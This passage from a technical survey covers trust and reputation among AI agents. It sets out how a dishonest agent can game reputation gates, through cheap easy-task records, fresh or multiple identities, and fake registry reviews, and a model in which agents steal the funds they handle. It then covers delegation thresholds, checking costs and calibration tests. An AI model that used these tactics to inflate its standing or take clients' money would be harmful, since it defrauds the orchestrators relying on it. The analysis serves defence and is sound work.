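An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing. After B easy tasks, the attacker's estimate is 0.1B / (0.1B + 1). Xia and Wang found that the attacker needed 64 easy tasks to win phone work again, which gives an estimate of 0.86. With two or more failures, 64 easy tasks were not enough.

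Xia and Wang consider this a high cost, but the cost depends on the price of an easy task. The formula uses only the ratio of easy tasks to failures, so 128 easy tasks, which would cost $1.28 at one cent each, would make up for two failures.

Their attacker also never succeeds at the target skill. An agent with the partner's 30% success rate on payments has a 30% chance of passing its first one. If it also had a perfect record on easy tasks, its estimate would then be 1.0. If it can register under a new identity after each failure, it has a 76% chance of getting such a record within four identities. A gate that required three attempts would be much harder to pass by luck, since the chance of three successes in a row is under 3%.

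Xia and Wang do not claim that the gate stops attackers who use many identities. Their analysis also leaves out work such as writing or translation, where an orchestrator may have to rely on customer ratings, which an attacker can fake.

### What a prior changes

Xia and Wang's formula has no prior, and they do not discuss adding one. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, adds the beta model's one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. An agent with B perfect easy tasks and no payments then gets:

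estimate for payments = (1 + 0.1B) / (2 + 0.1B)

| Perfect easy tasks | Estimate without a prior | Estimate with a prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The number of easy tasks now matters. Xia and Wang's results for the gate imply that an attacker needed an estimate somewhere between 0.76 and 0.86 to win the phone tasks. Reaching that would take between 22 and 54 easy tasks, or slightly fewer if the prior also lowered the honest agents' scores, so one is far too few and 24 is borderline. Dividing 24 tasks among six identities would leave each with an estimate of only 0.58.

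A prior also makes a cap useful. If the orchestrator counts all borrowed evidence as at most one task, the estimate cannot exceed 0.67, however many scripts the agent completes. The findings that one easy task is enough and that only a gate helps therefore depend on leaving out the prior. Even with a prior, an attacker can still reach 0.99 if there is no cap and easy tasks take little enough effort.

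### Records built on small stakes

The simple, low-risk tasks that Tomašev and colleagues warn about can make a record misleading even within a single domain. A tamper-proof ledger doesn't prevent this, because every entry is true.

Suppose an agent pays fifty $5 invoices correctly and then offers to pay one for $50,000. There is plenty of direct evidence of how it handles payments, so it passes the gate. But the large invoice may require something the small ones never tested, such as getting a second approval. The agent may also have behaved well only because the amounts were too small to be worth stealing.

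*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the second possibility. In each period, an agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money it is handling and starts again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. A better record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the increase in what it can steal outweighs the increase in what it can lose, so a better record makes cheating more tempting.

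For example, suppose an agent earns a 2% fee, could steal half of what it handles, and would pay 600 dollars to set up a new identity. If it handles 1,000 dollars a month, stealing 500 is not worth it because a new identity costs more than that. If it handles 100,000 dollars a month, it could steal 50,000, and honesty pays only if the future business it would lose by stealing is worth more than about 47,000 dollars.

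A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats reduces the temptation, but it also ties up honest agents' money, so a larger deposit never makes an agent better off in the model. Gatta and colleagues' results are theoretical and do not show how often real agents behave this way. An orchestrator that has logged the amount of each payment can at least see that this agent has only handled payments of up to five dollars.

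### Fresh identities and multiple identities

An agent can get rid of a bad record by registering under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. The partner's payment record gives it an expected reliability of 0.33 under the beta model, but a newcomer starts at 0.5. A new name also clears any log of broken rules. As long as registration is free, an agent gains from whitewashing whenever newcomers start with a better score than its own.

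Communities can respond by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Anyone who starts again under a new identity has to go through this again, which discourages misconduct. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population whose members can change identity and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. It is therefore hard to avoid putting honest newcomers at some disadvantage when identities are easy to replace.

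An attacker can also run many identities and have them praise each other, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

A reputation system is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged. According to Xia and Wang, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric system can be Sybil-proof. The intuition is that an attacker can copy the whole network of ratings using fake identities, one of which takes the place of the most trusted agent. A system that scores agents only by the pattern of ratings must give that fake identity the same score as the agent it copies.

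Asymmetric systems avoid this problem by giving some agents a special role, for example by starting from the trustor's own experience. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof, and proposes stricter requirements to rule out the most profitable attacks.

### Feedback in a real agent registry

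ERC-8004 is a public standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company has to run. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The researchers flagged reviewers as probable Sybils, meaning multiple identities controlled by one party, if their accounts were first funded by the same source.

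| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

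The last row is so low because the typical agent needed only one more top rating to pass 90. On Base, the median agent had received about 70 cents in payments, 259 times the cost of the manipulation. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from another account.

Shared funding does not prove fraud, because one company can fund accounts for many independent users. The flagged reviews also had mixed effects on scores. Among agents that also had other feedback, they raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone lost money as a result. The lack of evidence behind the reviews is a more basic problem, because it affects nearly every record, no matter who wrote it.

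The records would also be hard to sort by domain. Reviewers choose their own labels, and the same field may hold a rating, a response time or an amount of revenue. Even the label "review" covers scores out of 5 and out of 100. The standard's specification warns against averaging over all reviewers and leaves users to decide which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist.

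### Making fake reputations expensive

One remedy is to tie every agent to a verified person or company, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. Other agents can then see when many identities belong to the same owner. But someone has to verify these owners, and an open market may not have an authority that everyone accepts.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses past payments to rate providers separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at whom else those customers pay. Fake customers therefore have to spend real money at providers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating cannot exceed the amount it spends there, provided it controls none of those providers.

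They tested this on payment records for 813 buyers. Getting a fake provider to the top of every buyer's list would cost $8,259 under their best method, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. Counting shared customers predicted the buyers' next choices about equally well, but an attacker could manipulate it for $358. The protection is weaker for a single large target. Reaching the top of the biggest buyer's list would cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612.

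Anduin's ratings also reflect whom customers pay rather than how good the work is, and they do not separate different kinds of service. A provider with many real customers for easy work could therefore still use its rating to gain trust in another domain.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits the money at risk instead of trying to perfect the score. Honest agents decide how much money they are willing to risk on others, and an attacker cannot raise that total by creating more identities.

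### The cost to honest newcomers

Xia and Wang's gate did not disadvantage honest agents in their test, but all 14 had already attempted every skill, so the test did not cover newcomers. An honest agent with an excellent record on Venmo and no attempts on Splitwise would lose relevant evidence when it had no other evidence to offer. Anduin has a similar drawback, because a new provider has no rating until one of the buyer's fellow customers pays it.

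This agent does somewhat better under a capped prior, which could give it an estimate of up to 0.67, compared with 0.5 if the orchestrator used the prior but borrowed nothing. Both estimates are still below an established agent's 0.8, so an orchestrator that always picks the highest estimate will never give the newcomer its first task. A strict gate therefore does the most harm when newcomers have no other way to earn direct evidence.

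The orchestrator could set aside a few small payments for newcomers and check each one. An agent with a 90% success rate would get three in a row right 73% of the time, compared with under 3% for an agent with a 30% success rate. If the weaker agent could create new identities for free, it could keep applying and would pass about once in every 37 tries. Each application should therefore cost something, such as a refundable deposit, although honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Three small successes are weak evidence that an agent can handle a 50,000-dollar invoice, so the orchestrator should then raise the payment limit gradually.

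## How the stakes change the decision to rely

The partner's coding record gives it an expected reliability of 0.833. To decide whether to give it a coding task, an orchestrator also needs to know how bad a failure would be and what other options it has. Jøsang calls the estimate reliability trust, and the willingness to depend on the partner in this situation decision trust. A model of the decision needs a threshold to turn the estimate, which is a matter of degree, into a yes or no.

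### Marsh's cooperation threshold

In 1994 Stephen Marsh, then at the University of Stirling, published one of the earliest formal models of trust for software agents. Marsh explains it again in *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of a later textbook, as a comparison between how much trust the trustor has and how much it needs. Marsh calls the trust it has situational trust:

situational trust = utility × importance × general trust

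Utility is what the trustor stands to gain, and importance is how much it wants the job done. General trust is the trustor's overall estimate of the trustee, such as an average over past dealings. It ranges from −1 for complete distrust to just under 1. Marsh excludes 1 because someone who trusts blindly has not considered the risk.

The trust it needs is the cooperation threshold:

cooperation threshold = (perceived risk / perceived competence) × importance

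The trustor delegates if its situational trust is above the threshold, which depends on both the domain and the stakes. Suppose an orchestrator sets utility at 0.8, importance at 0.9 and general trust in the partner at 0.6, which gives a situational trust of 0.43. For a coding task with a perceived risk of 0.3 and a perceived competence of 0.9, the threshold is 0.30, so it delegates. For a payment with the same risk but a competence of 0.3, the threshold is 0.90, so it refuses. If the risk of the coding task doubles, the threshold rises to 0.60 and it refuses that task too.

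Marsh meant importance to raise the threshold, so that a trustor would be more careful with important jobs. But importance also raises situational trust by the same factor, so it cancels out of the comparison. The orchestrator would make the same three decisions if importance were 0.1.

Marsh's 1994 version also allowed negative utility. The product of a negative utility and a negative general trust is positive, so an orchestrator could appear to trust an agent it distrusts. That version also added general trust to competence in the threshold formula, so strong distrust could produce a negative threshold that even a distrusted agent might pass. Marsh recognised these problems. The textbook version keeps utility positive and leaves general trust out of the threshold.

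The lack of units is harder to fix. *A Classification of Trust Systems* lists Marsh's values as ratings, a separate category from probabilities. No record of results could show that a perceived risk of 0.3 is wrong, or that 0.43 and 0.30 belong on the same scale. *A Review on Computational Trust Models for Multi-Agent Systems* (2009) says that Marsh's model derives trust only from the agent's direct interactions, so it cannot use an adviser's report. Marsh presents the formulas as a framework that people can adapt with their own measures.

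### A threshold based on costs

Costs give the threshold a unit. Suppose a failure would cost the orchestrator L, and a safe alternative, such as a human bookkeeper, would cost c and always work. Delegating is free, and the partner succeeds with probability p. The expected cost of delegating is then (1 − p)L, which is lower than c when

p > 1 − c/L

The table applies this rule to the partner's expected reliability, with a safe alternative that costs 5 dollars.

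| Loss from a failure | Threshold | Coding task (0.833) | Payment (0.333) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.17 | Delegate | Delegate |
| $20 | 0.75 | Delegate | Use the alternative |
| $50 | 0.90 | Use the alternative | Use the alternative |
| $500 | 0.99 | Use the alternative | Use the alternative |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to L. The partner is worth using for code if a failure costs less than six times as much as the alternative, and for payments if a failure costs less than one and a half times as much. If the partner charges a fee, the orchestrator subtracts it from c. If the alternative costs more than a failure, the threshold is below zero and any partner is worth using. Jøsang's example of the old rope is close to this case in a real fire, because staying in the building is about as bad as falling.

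The threshold for relying on another agent rises smoothly with the possible loss. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly argue that even decisions with small risks require some trust, and that greater perceived risk requires more. They are disputing Deutsch's 1958 definition, which limited trust to situations where the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit.

In a passage that Jøsang quotes, Falcone and Castelfranchi also object to relying on expected cost, writing that some dangers may seem "an intolerable risk" however unlikely the failure and however large the reward. The rule does allow any loss if p is high enough. But if a failure would lose a million dollars and the alternative costs 5 dollars, the threshold is 0.999995. Under the beta model, an agent would need about 200,000 successes without a failure to reach it, so the orchestrator would still refuse almost every agent.

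### How much the trustor can afford to lose

The rule treats a loss of 10,000 dollars as ten times as bad as a loss of 1,000. That is wrong for a small company that would survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. In *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, Jøsang and Lo Presti (2004) therefore add another factor to the decision, which is the share of its capital the trustor is willing to risk.

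They begin with the expected gain. If a failure loses the whole investment and a success returns a profit of G times the investment, the deal is favourable on average when p is above 1/(1 + G). For a deal that would double the trustor's money, G is 1 and p has to be above 0.5, whatever the amount. But most people would not bet everything they own on a 51% chance of doubling it. Jøsang and Lo Presti illustrate this caution with a formula for the largest share of capital, F, that a trustor would risk:

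F = p^(λ/G)

λ is at least 1, and a higher value means a more cautious trustor. Solving the formula for p gives the lowest probability of success at which the trustor will risk a given share of its capital. With λ = 5 and a chance to double its money, a trustor needs a probability of 0.63 to risk a tenth of its capital, 0.87 to risk half and 0.98 to risk nine tenths.

Jøsang and Lo Presti then measure decision trust by how far p is from this cut-off, on a scale from −1 to 1 with zero at the cut-off. An agent with an estimated reliability of 0.833 gets a decision trust of 0.55 when a tenth of the capital is at risk, but −0.04 when half is.

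Jøsang and Lo Presti offer the formula only as an example. They do not explain how to find a trustor's λ, and they chose a linear scale for decision trust because they had no data to support another. The formula also accepts some bets that lose money on average. With λ = 5, a trustor with a 40% chance of doubling its money would risk 1% of its capital. That may describe people who buy lottery tickets, one of their examples, but it is a poor policy for an orchestrator.

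A simpler way to include risk aversion is to adjust L. If losing 10,000 dollars would close a business, its owner might count that loss as 50,000. If the alternative costs 500 dollars, the threshold rises from 0.95 to 0.99.

### Three jobs in two domains

A trustor that expects to use a partner again also has to consider what it will learn. Chu and Huang give an example with three jobs from their benchmark of how language models decide whether to rely on partners. The first and third jobs are in domain X, and the second is in domain Y. In the running example, X could be payments and Y coding.

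In each domain, the partner is either good, with a 90% success rate, or weak, with a 30% success rate. The orchestrator doesn't know which. It initially assigns a 70% probability to the partner being good in X and, independently, 70% to it being good in Y. For each job, it can delegate to the partner for free and see the result, or pay for a backup that always works but gives no information about the partner.

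After the first job, a software change can affect the partner's state, but only in X. There is a 40% chance that the change redraws that state, with good and weak equally likely. Otherwise the state stays the same. The orchestrator knows these probabilities but cannot see what happened.

Before any results, the chance of success in either domain is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. If the first job succeeds, the orchestrator updates its estimate for X as follows:

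- The probability that the partner was good in X rises from 0.70 to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875.
- The software change lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
- The chance of success at the final job is therefore 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275 = 0.735.
- The expected loss from delegating that job is 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup fee of 3.5.

If the first job fails, the probability that the partner was good falls to 0.25, and the software change raises it to 0.35. The partner's chance of success at the final job is then 0.51 and the expected loss from delegating is 5.88, so the backup is the better choice. If the orchestrator used the backup for the first job, it has learned nothing about the partner. It estimates the partner's chance of success at the final job as 0.672, which is too low to delegate.

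| Job | Loss | Backup fee | Threshold | Chance of success | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First X job | 4 | 1.8 | 0.55 | 0.72 | Delegate |
| Y job | 8 | 2.6 | 0.675 | 0.72 | Delegate |
| Final X job, after a success in X | 12 | 3.5 | 0.708 | 0.735 | Delegate |
| Final X job, after a failure in X | 12 | 3.5 | 0.708 | 0.51 | Backup |
| Final X job, with no earlier result in X | 12 | 3.5 | 0.708 | 0.672 | Backup |

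The result of the Y job does not affect the final decision. The example assumes the two domains are independent, so the right coupling strength between them is zero. Even if the partner fails at Y, its chance of success at the final X job is still 0.735.

The orchestrator can now compare the total cost of its two possible first moves:

- Delegate first: 1.12 + 2.24 + (0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5) = 6.63
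- Use the backup first: 1.8 + 2.24 + 3.5 = 7.54

Delegating first saves 0.91. The first job accounts for 0.68 of this, because its expected loss of 1.12 is lower than the fee of 1.8. The other 0.23 comes from what the orchestrator learns, because a first success lets it avoid the backup fee on the last job.

That information could be enough to change the decision on the first job. If the first backup cost only 1.0, the threshold for that job would be 0.75, and an orchestrator considering the job alone would use the backup, but delegating would still be better overall, at 6.63 against 6.74 for using the backup. The information is useful only while the partner stays similar enough. If the chance of a redraw were above about 52%, even a first success would leave the estimate for the final job below 0.708, so the orchestrator would buy the last backup whatever happened in the first job.

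### Whether a short record deserves less trust

An agent with 834 successes in 1,000 coding tasks has exactly the same expected reliability under the beta model as the partner with 9 successes in 10, 0.833. An orchestrator that minimises expected cost on a single task therefore has no reason to prefer the longer record, even when the stakes are high. If a failure costs 20 dollars, delegating to either agent has an expected cost of 3.33 dollars. The partner's true reliability p might be above or below 0.833, but these possibilities balance out because the expected cost is linear in p.

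High stakes already raise the threshold for relying on an agent, so an orchestrator that also lowers its estimate of the agent's reliability because of the stakes counts them twice. Even a risk-averse trustor has no reason to penalise uncertainty about that estimate here, because a single task can only succeed or fail, and the chance of failure is one in six with either agent.

This changes when the orchestrator has more than one task to delegate. Suppose the threshold is 0.84, so both agents fall just short. One more success would raise the partner's expected reliability to 0.846 but leave the other agent's at 0.833. If many tasks remain, it may be worth giving the partner one to test whether it is reliable enough, preferably one where failure would do little harm. The chance to learn is therefore a reason to rely more on an agent with a short record.

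Risk aversion has the opposite effect if the orchestrator has to commit many tasks at once. With 100 coding tasks, it should expect about 17 failures from either agent. But the partner has a 12% chance of failing more than 30, compared with well under 1% for the agent with the longer record. If more than 30 failures would make the project fail, it is worth paying extra for the agent with the longer record.

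Another reason for caution is that the agent with the best record may just have been lucky. Suppose a platform lists 100 agents that each succeed at half of their tasks, and each has attempted ten. There is a 66% chance that at least one of them has nine or more successes. If one does, an orchestrator that picks the agent with the best record will estimate that agent's reliability at 0.833 or higher, when it is really 0.5. Such an agent would almost certainly not succeed at 834 of 1,000 tasks by luck.

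### The Wilson lower bound as a cautious rule

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution* recommends comparing the Wilson lower bound with the threshold when the stakes are high. For an agent with a raw success rate of r over n tasks in a domain, the bound is

[r + z²/2n − z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows its effect when the safe alternative costs 5 dollars.

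| Record | Expected reliability | Wilson lower bound | Largest acceptable loss, using expected reliability | Largest acceptable loss, using the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 9 in 10 | 0.833 | 0.596 | $30.00 | $12.40 |
| Payments, 3 in 10 | 0.333 | 0.108 | $7.50 | $5.60 |
| 834 in 1,000 | 0.833 | 0.810 | $30.00 | $26.30 |

With a possible loss of 20 dollars, the threshold is 0.75. The cautious rule rejects the partner for coding and accepts the agent with the longer record. If the partner's true reliability is 0.833, caution wastes 1.67 dollars per task, because the orchestrator pays 5 dollars to avoid an expected loss of 3.33 dollars. If the partner was just lucky and its true reliability is 0.5, caution saves 5 dollars per task. If these are the only two possibilities, the cautious rule costs less on average when the chance that the partner was just lucky is above one in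 four.

The bound is crude because its 95% level is a statistical convention unrelated to the stakes. It also makes it harder for new agents to qualify. An agent with no failures needs 12 successes to reach a threshold of 0.75 and 381 to reach 0.99, compared with 2 and 98 under the beta model.

A realistic prior addresses selection more directly than the lower bound does. If the orchestrator has evidence that most agents on the platform succeed about half the time, it can start from ten imaginary successes and ten imaginary failures instead of one of each. The record of 9 successes in 10 then gives an expected reliability of 0.63, below the threshold of 0.75. The lower bound is more useful when the orchestrator has little information about how the other agents perform.

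### When checking is worth its price

An orchestrator can also pay for a test before it decides. Chu and Huang value a test by how much it lowers expected later costs, assuming that the trustor makes the best choices with or without it. The test is worth buying if this reduction is larger than its fee.

Suppose the first X job in the example succeeded, and the orchestrator can now buy a test that reveals whether the partner is currently good in X. Without the test, it would delegate the final job at an expected cost of 3.18. The test has a 72.5% chance of showing that the partner is good, in which case delegating costs 1.2 on average. Otherwise the orchestrator pays 3.5 for the backup. The expected cost with the test is therefore 1.83, so the test is worth up to 1.35. A test of the partner's state in Y would be worth nothing now, because no result could change the decision about X.

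Even a test in the right domain is worthless if it can't change the decision. Suppose a payment could lose 500 dollars and the alternative costs 5, so the threshold for relying on the partner is 0.99. Five successful trial payments would raise the partner's expected reliability from 0.33 to only 0.53, so the orchestrator would still use the alternative.

Other tests are useful but cost more than they save. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source. The result would lower the team's expected later costs by 0.046, so buying the test raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. In 17 of the 74 scenarios that offer a choice of two tests before any work begins, neither test would help even if it were free.

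The same logic applies to checking finished work. Suppose a reviewer catches every error before it does harm, and the orchestrator then pays 5 dollars for the alternative. The table shows the highest fee worth paying for such a review.

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Coding task | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | $0.83 | $1.67 |
| $20 | $2.50 | $1.67 |
| $60 | $4.17 | $1.67 |
| $600 | $4.17 | $1.67 |

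A review is worth nothing in the first row because fixing an error costs as much as leaving it. Its value then rises with the stakes until the orchestrator would otherwise use the safe alternative. From that point, the review saves part of the alternative's 5-dollar cost, however large the possible loss. When the stakes are 60 dollars, the orchestrator should not accept the partner's code unchecked, but relying on the partner with a 2-dollar review costs less than using the alternative.

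In the table, a bad history makes a review more valuable only when the stakes are low. Once a failure costs 20 dollars, a review is worth more for the partner's code than for its payments, because about two in three payments would fail the review and the orchestrator would have to pay for the alternative anyway. This conflicts with a common intuition. According to Jøsang and Lo Presti, under a 1998 model by Manchala, verification should increase as transactions become more expensive and as the other party's history gets worse.

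Real reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches only 90% of them, a review of the partner's code is still worth up to 3.25 dollars when a failure costs 60 dollars. When a failure costs 600 dollars, the missed errors alone cost an average of 10 dollars per task, so the orchestrator should pay 5 dollars for the alternative even if the review is free.

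## What calibrated trust is and how a test can measure it

An evaluator can't tell from a single choice whether an orchestrator's trust in its partner is calibrated. An orchestrator that pays for a backup instead of sending the partner an invoice may have read the partner's payment record correctly, or it may pay for the backup every time, whatever the record. To find out which, the evaluator needs a standard for the right amount of trust and a set of cases in which good and bad reasons lead to different choices.

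### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the vocabulary for this standard comes from research on people who work with machines. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two ways these people go wrong. Some rely on a machine too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Others reject a machine that would help them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

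Calibration is how closely trust matches what the trustee can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the trustee's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. An orchestrator can make both mistakes with the same partner. If the partner's true success rates are 90% at coding and 30% at payments, an orchestrator that relies on the platform's 60% score distrusts the partner on coding and overtrusts it on payments.

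Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the partners on a platform have true success rates from 10% to 90%, but an orchestrator's estimates only range from 45% to 55%. The orchestrator may still rank the partners correctly and choose well between them. But it will never delegate a job that requires a 90% chance of success, even to a partner that succeeds 90% of the time.

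Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular part of the trustee or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the orchestrator has separate levels of trust for the partner's code and its payments. With high temporal specificity, its trust changes soon after the partner's reliability does, for example when a provider replaces the underlying model. Lee and See also include changes of situation in temporal specificity, so a trustor that doubts a sensor just after a sandstorm shows high temporal specificity.

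Lee and See recommend high specificity of both kinds, but when evidence is scarce, highly specific trust can change because of chance. For example, an orchestrator that abandons the partner after one failed script is probably reacting to bad luck. A test should therefore reward an orchestrator that changes its trust only when the evidence justifies it.

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a weaker sense, in which estimates are calibrated if tasks given a 60% chance of success succeed 60% of the time. By that standard, the platform's 60% score is perfectly calibrated for an even mix of coding and payments, although it doesn't help in choosing between them.

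### Scoring the estimate and scoring the choice

An evaluator can score the orchestrator's estimate of the partner's reliability or its choice to rely on the partner. A common score for estimates is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the stated probability that task i will succeed, and yᵢ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. In an even mix of coding and payments, an orchestrator that always says 60% has an expected score of 0.24. One that says 90% for coding and 30% for payments gets 0.15, so the Brier score rewards specificity as well as calibration.

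Even correct probabilities don't score zero, because nobody can predict exactly which tasks will fail. If the evaluator designed the task and knows the correct probability p, it can remove this luck by scoring with (q − p)² instead.

Regret scores the choice. It is the expected cost of what the orchestrator did, minus the expected cost of the best option:

regret = C(choice, p) − C(best choice, p)

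Both costs use the correct probability p, not the orchestrator's estimate. For a single job, delegating costs (1 − p)L and using a backup costs c, as in the previous section. Chu and Huang use the same definition but add the expected cost of all later jobs, to account for the value of what a choice reveals about the partner.

An orchestrator can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose using a backup carries a loss of 1, a failed coding job carries a loss of 10, and the correct probability of success is 0.833, the partner's expected reliability under the beta model. Delegating then has an expected loss of 1.67, so the backup is the better choice.

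| Stated probability | Squared error | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0 | Delegate | 0.67 |
| 0.55 | 0.08 | Backup | 0 |

The orchestrator in the top row knows the partner's exact reliability but ignores how much a failure would cost. The other orchestrator has a poor estimate that happens to be on the right side of the threshold, which is 0.9 here. If a failure cost 4, the threshold would be 0.75, and the same estimate would lead it to choose the backup, which costs 1, when delegating costs 0.67.

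Testing at several levels of stakes therefore exposes bad estimates. An orchestrator that acts on an estimate q chooses wrongly only at thresholds between q and p. Its regret there, as a share of the possible loss, is the distance from the threshold to p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the regret is (q − p)²/2, exactly half the squared error.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a general form of this result, which dates from 1966. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, so a good score can hide a serious failure at the threshold that matters. Suppose the partner's true success rate is 0.90 and the orchestrator's estimate is 0.995. The squared error is only 0.009. But if a failure causes a loss of 100 and using the backup causes a loss of 1, the orchestrator will delegate, with a regret of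 9.

One alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that this score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues instead propose averaging only over thresholds that could plausibly arise. For example, an evaluator of payment agents might use the range from 0.9 to 0.999 and ignore how well the orchestrator would handle low-stakes jobs.

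### Telling a bad estimate from a bad choice

If an orchestrator states an estimate and also makes a choice, the evaluator can find out which of them caused the regret. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide it into two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Belief loss is the regret the orchestrator would have if it acted on its stated estimate. The optimization residual is its total regret minus its belief loss. In the table above, the orchestrator that said 0.833 and delegated has a belief loss of 0 and a residual of 0.67. The residual can be negative. If an orchestrator says 0.95 but pays for the backup anyway, its belief loss is 0.67, its residual is −0.67 and its total regret is zero.

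Sun and colleagues showed models tables of past cases and asked them, in separate prompts, for the probability of an outcome and for decisions at nine thresholds. On problems with at most one feature, GPT-5.5 made no errors with medium reasoning effort but had large residuals without reasoning. On problems with five features, Claude Sonnet 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses came mainly from inaccurate probability estimates, even at high reasoning effort.

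When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities directly, its choices without reasoning were consistent with those probabilities only 87% to 90% of the time. Training models only to estimate probabilities did not reliably improve their decisions, and training them only to decide improved their choices but not their estimates. An evaluator therefore can't infer good reliance from good estimates, or good estimates from good reliance.

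### What an evaluator can observe

Researchers have measured trust between language models in at least four ways, and each can respond to something other than trust.

| Measure | What the trustor does | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates statements about the partner | A habit of agreeing or being polite |
| Trust game | Gives the partner money that it may or may not return | Generosity |
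| Persuasion | Changes an answer after the partner argues against it | The argument, and what the trustor already knows |
| Costly checking | Pays to inspect the partner's work | General caution |

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared the first three in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model as trustor and trustee in each conversation. They tried to build trust in 24 ways. In some, the trustee made small talk for three turns, following instructions such as to use humor or offer compliments. In others, the trustor received a prewritten friendly conversation, or a system prompt (standing instructions) describing the trustee as, for example, a long-time collaborator.

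They then measured the trustor's trust:

- The questionnaire had 18 questions adapted from a psychological scale for close relationships, covering dependability, faith and predictability.
- The investment games had 36 versions, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
- The persuasion tests used 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. The trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer, with the same argument whatever had come before.

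Small talk alone raised the persuasion rate on the yes-or-no questions by 16 to 18 percentage points, averaged across the models. But the measures often moved in different directions. When the system prompt compared the trustee to a trusted confidant and the two models then chatted, the trustor's faith score rose by 12 points and its persuasion rate by 18, while its investment in the $100,000 games fell by 13.

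To compare the measures, Buyl and colleagues ranked the 24 methods by how much each raised every score, then correlated the rankings.

| Measures compared | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Parts of the questionnaire with each other | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Investment games with each other | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| The two persuasion tests | 0.88 |
| Questionnaire and investment | −0.54 to −0.04 |
| Questionnaire and persuasion | −0.34 to 0.13 |
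| Investment and persuasion | −0.26 to −0.04 |

A method that made the trustor report more trust therefore did not generally make it act more trustingly. Buyl and colleagues suggest that reported trust comes mainly from social cues and sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell others what they want to hear. A model that has just exchanged compliments may stay complimentary when its partner asks whether the model finds it dependable. In an investment game, the model has to choose a sum of money instead, so it has less reason to be polite and more reason to calculate.

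The evidence that reported trust fails to predict behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the two move in opposite directions. With only 24 methods, a correlation has to be about 0.4 or larger to be clearly different from zero, and only 2 of the 15 correlations between the questionnaire and the other measures are that large.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the tests. One system prompt described the trustor as "open to persuasion", so a higher persuasion rate may just show that the trustor followed instructions. Some games involved a gift with no prospect of a return, which measures generosity rather than trust. Several questions fit a close personal relationship better than a delegated task, such as whether the trustor feels uncomfortable with its "emotional investment" in the relationship.

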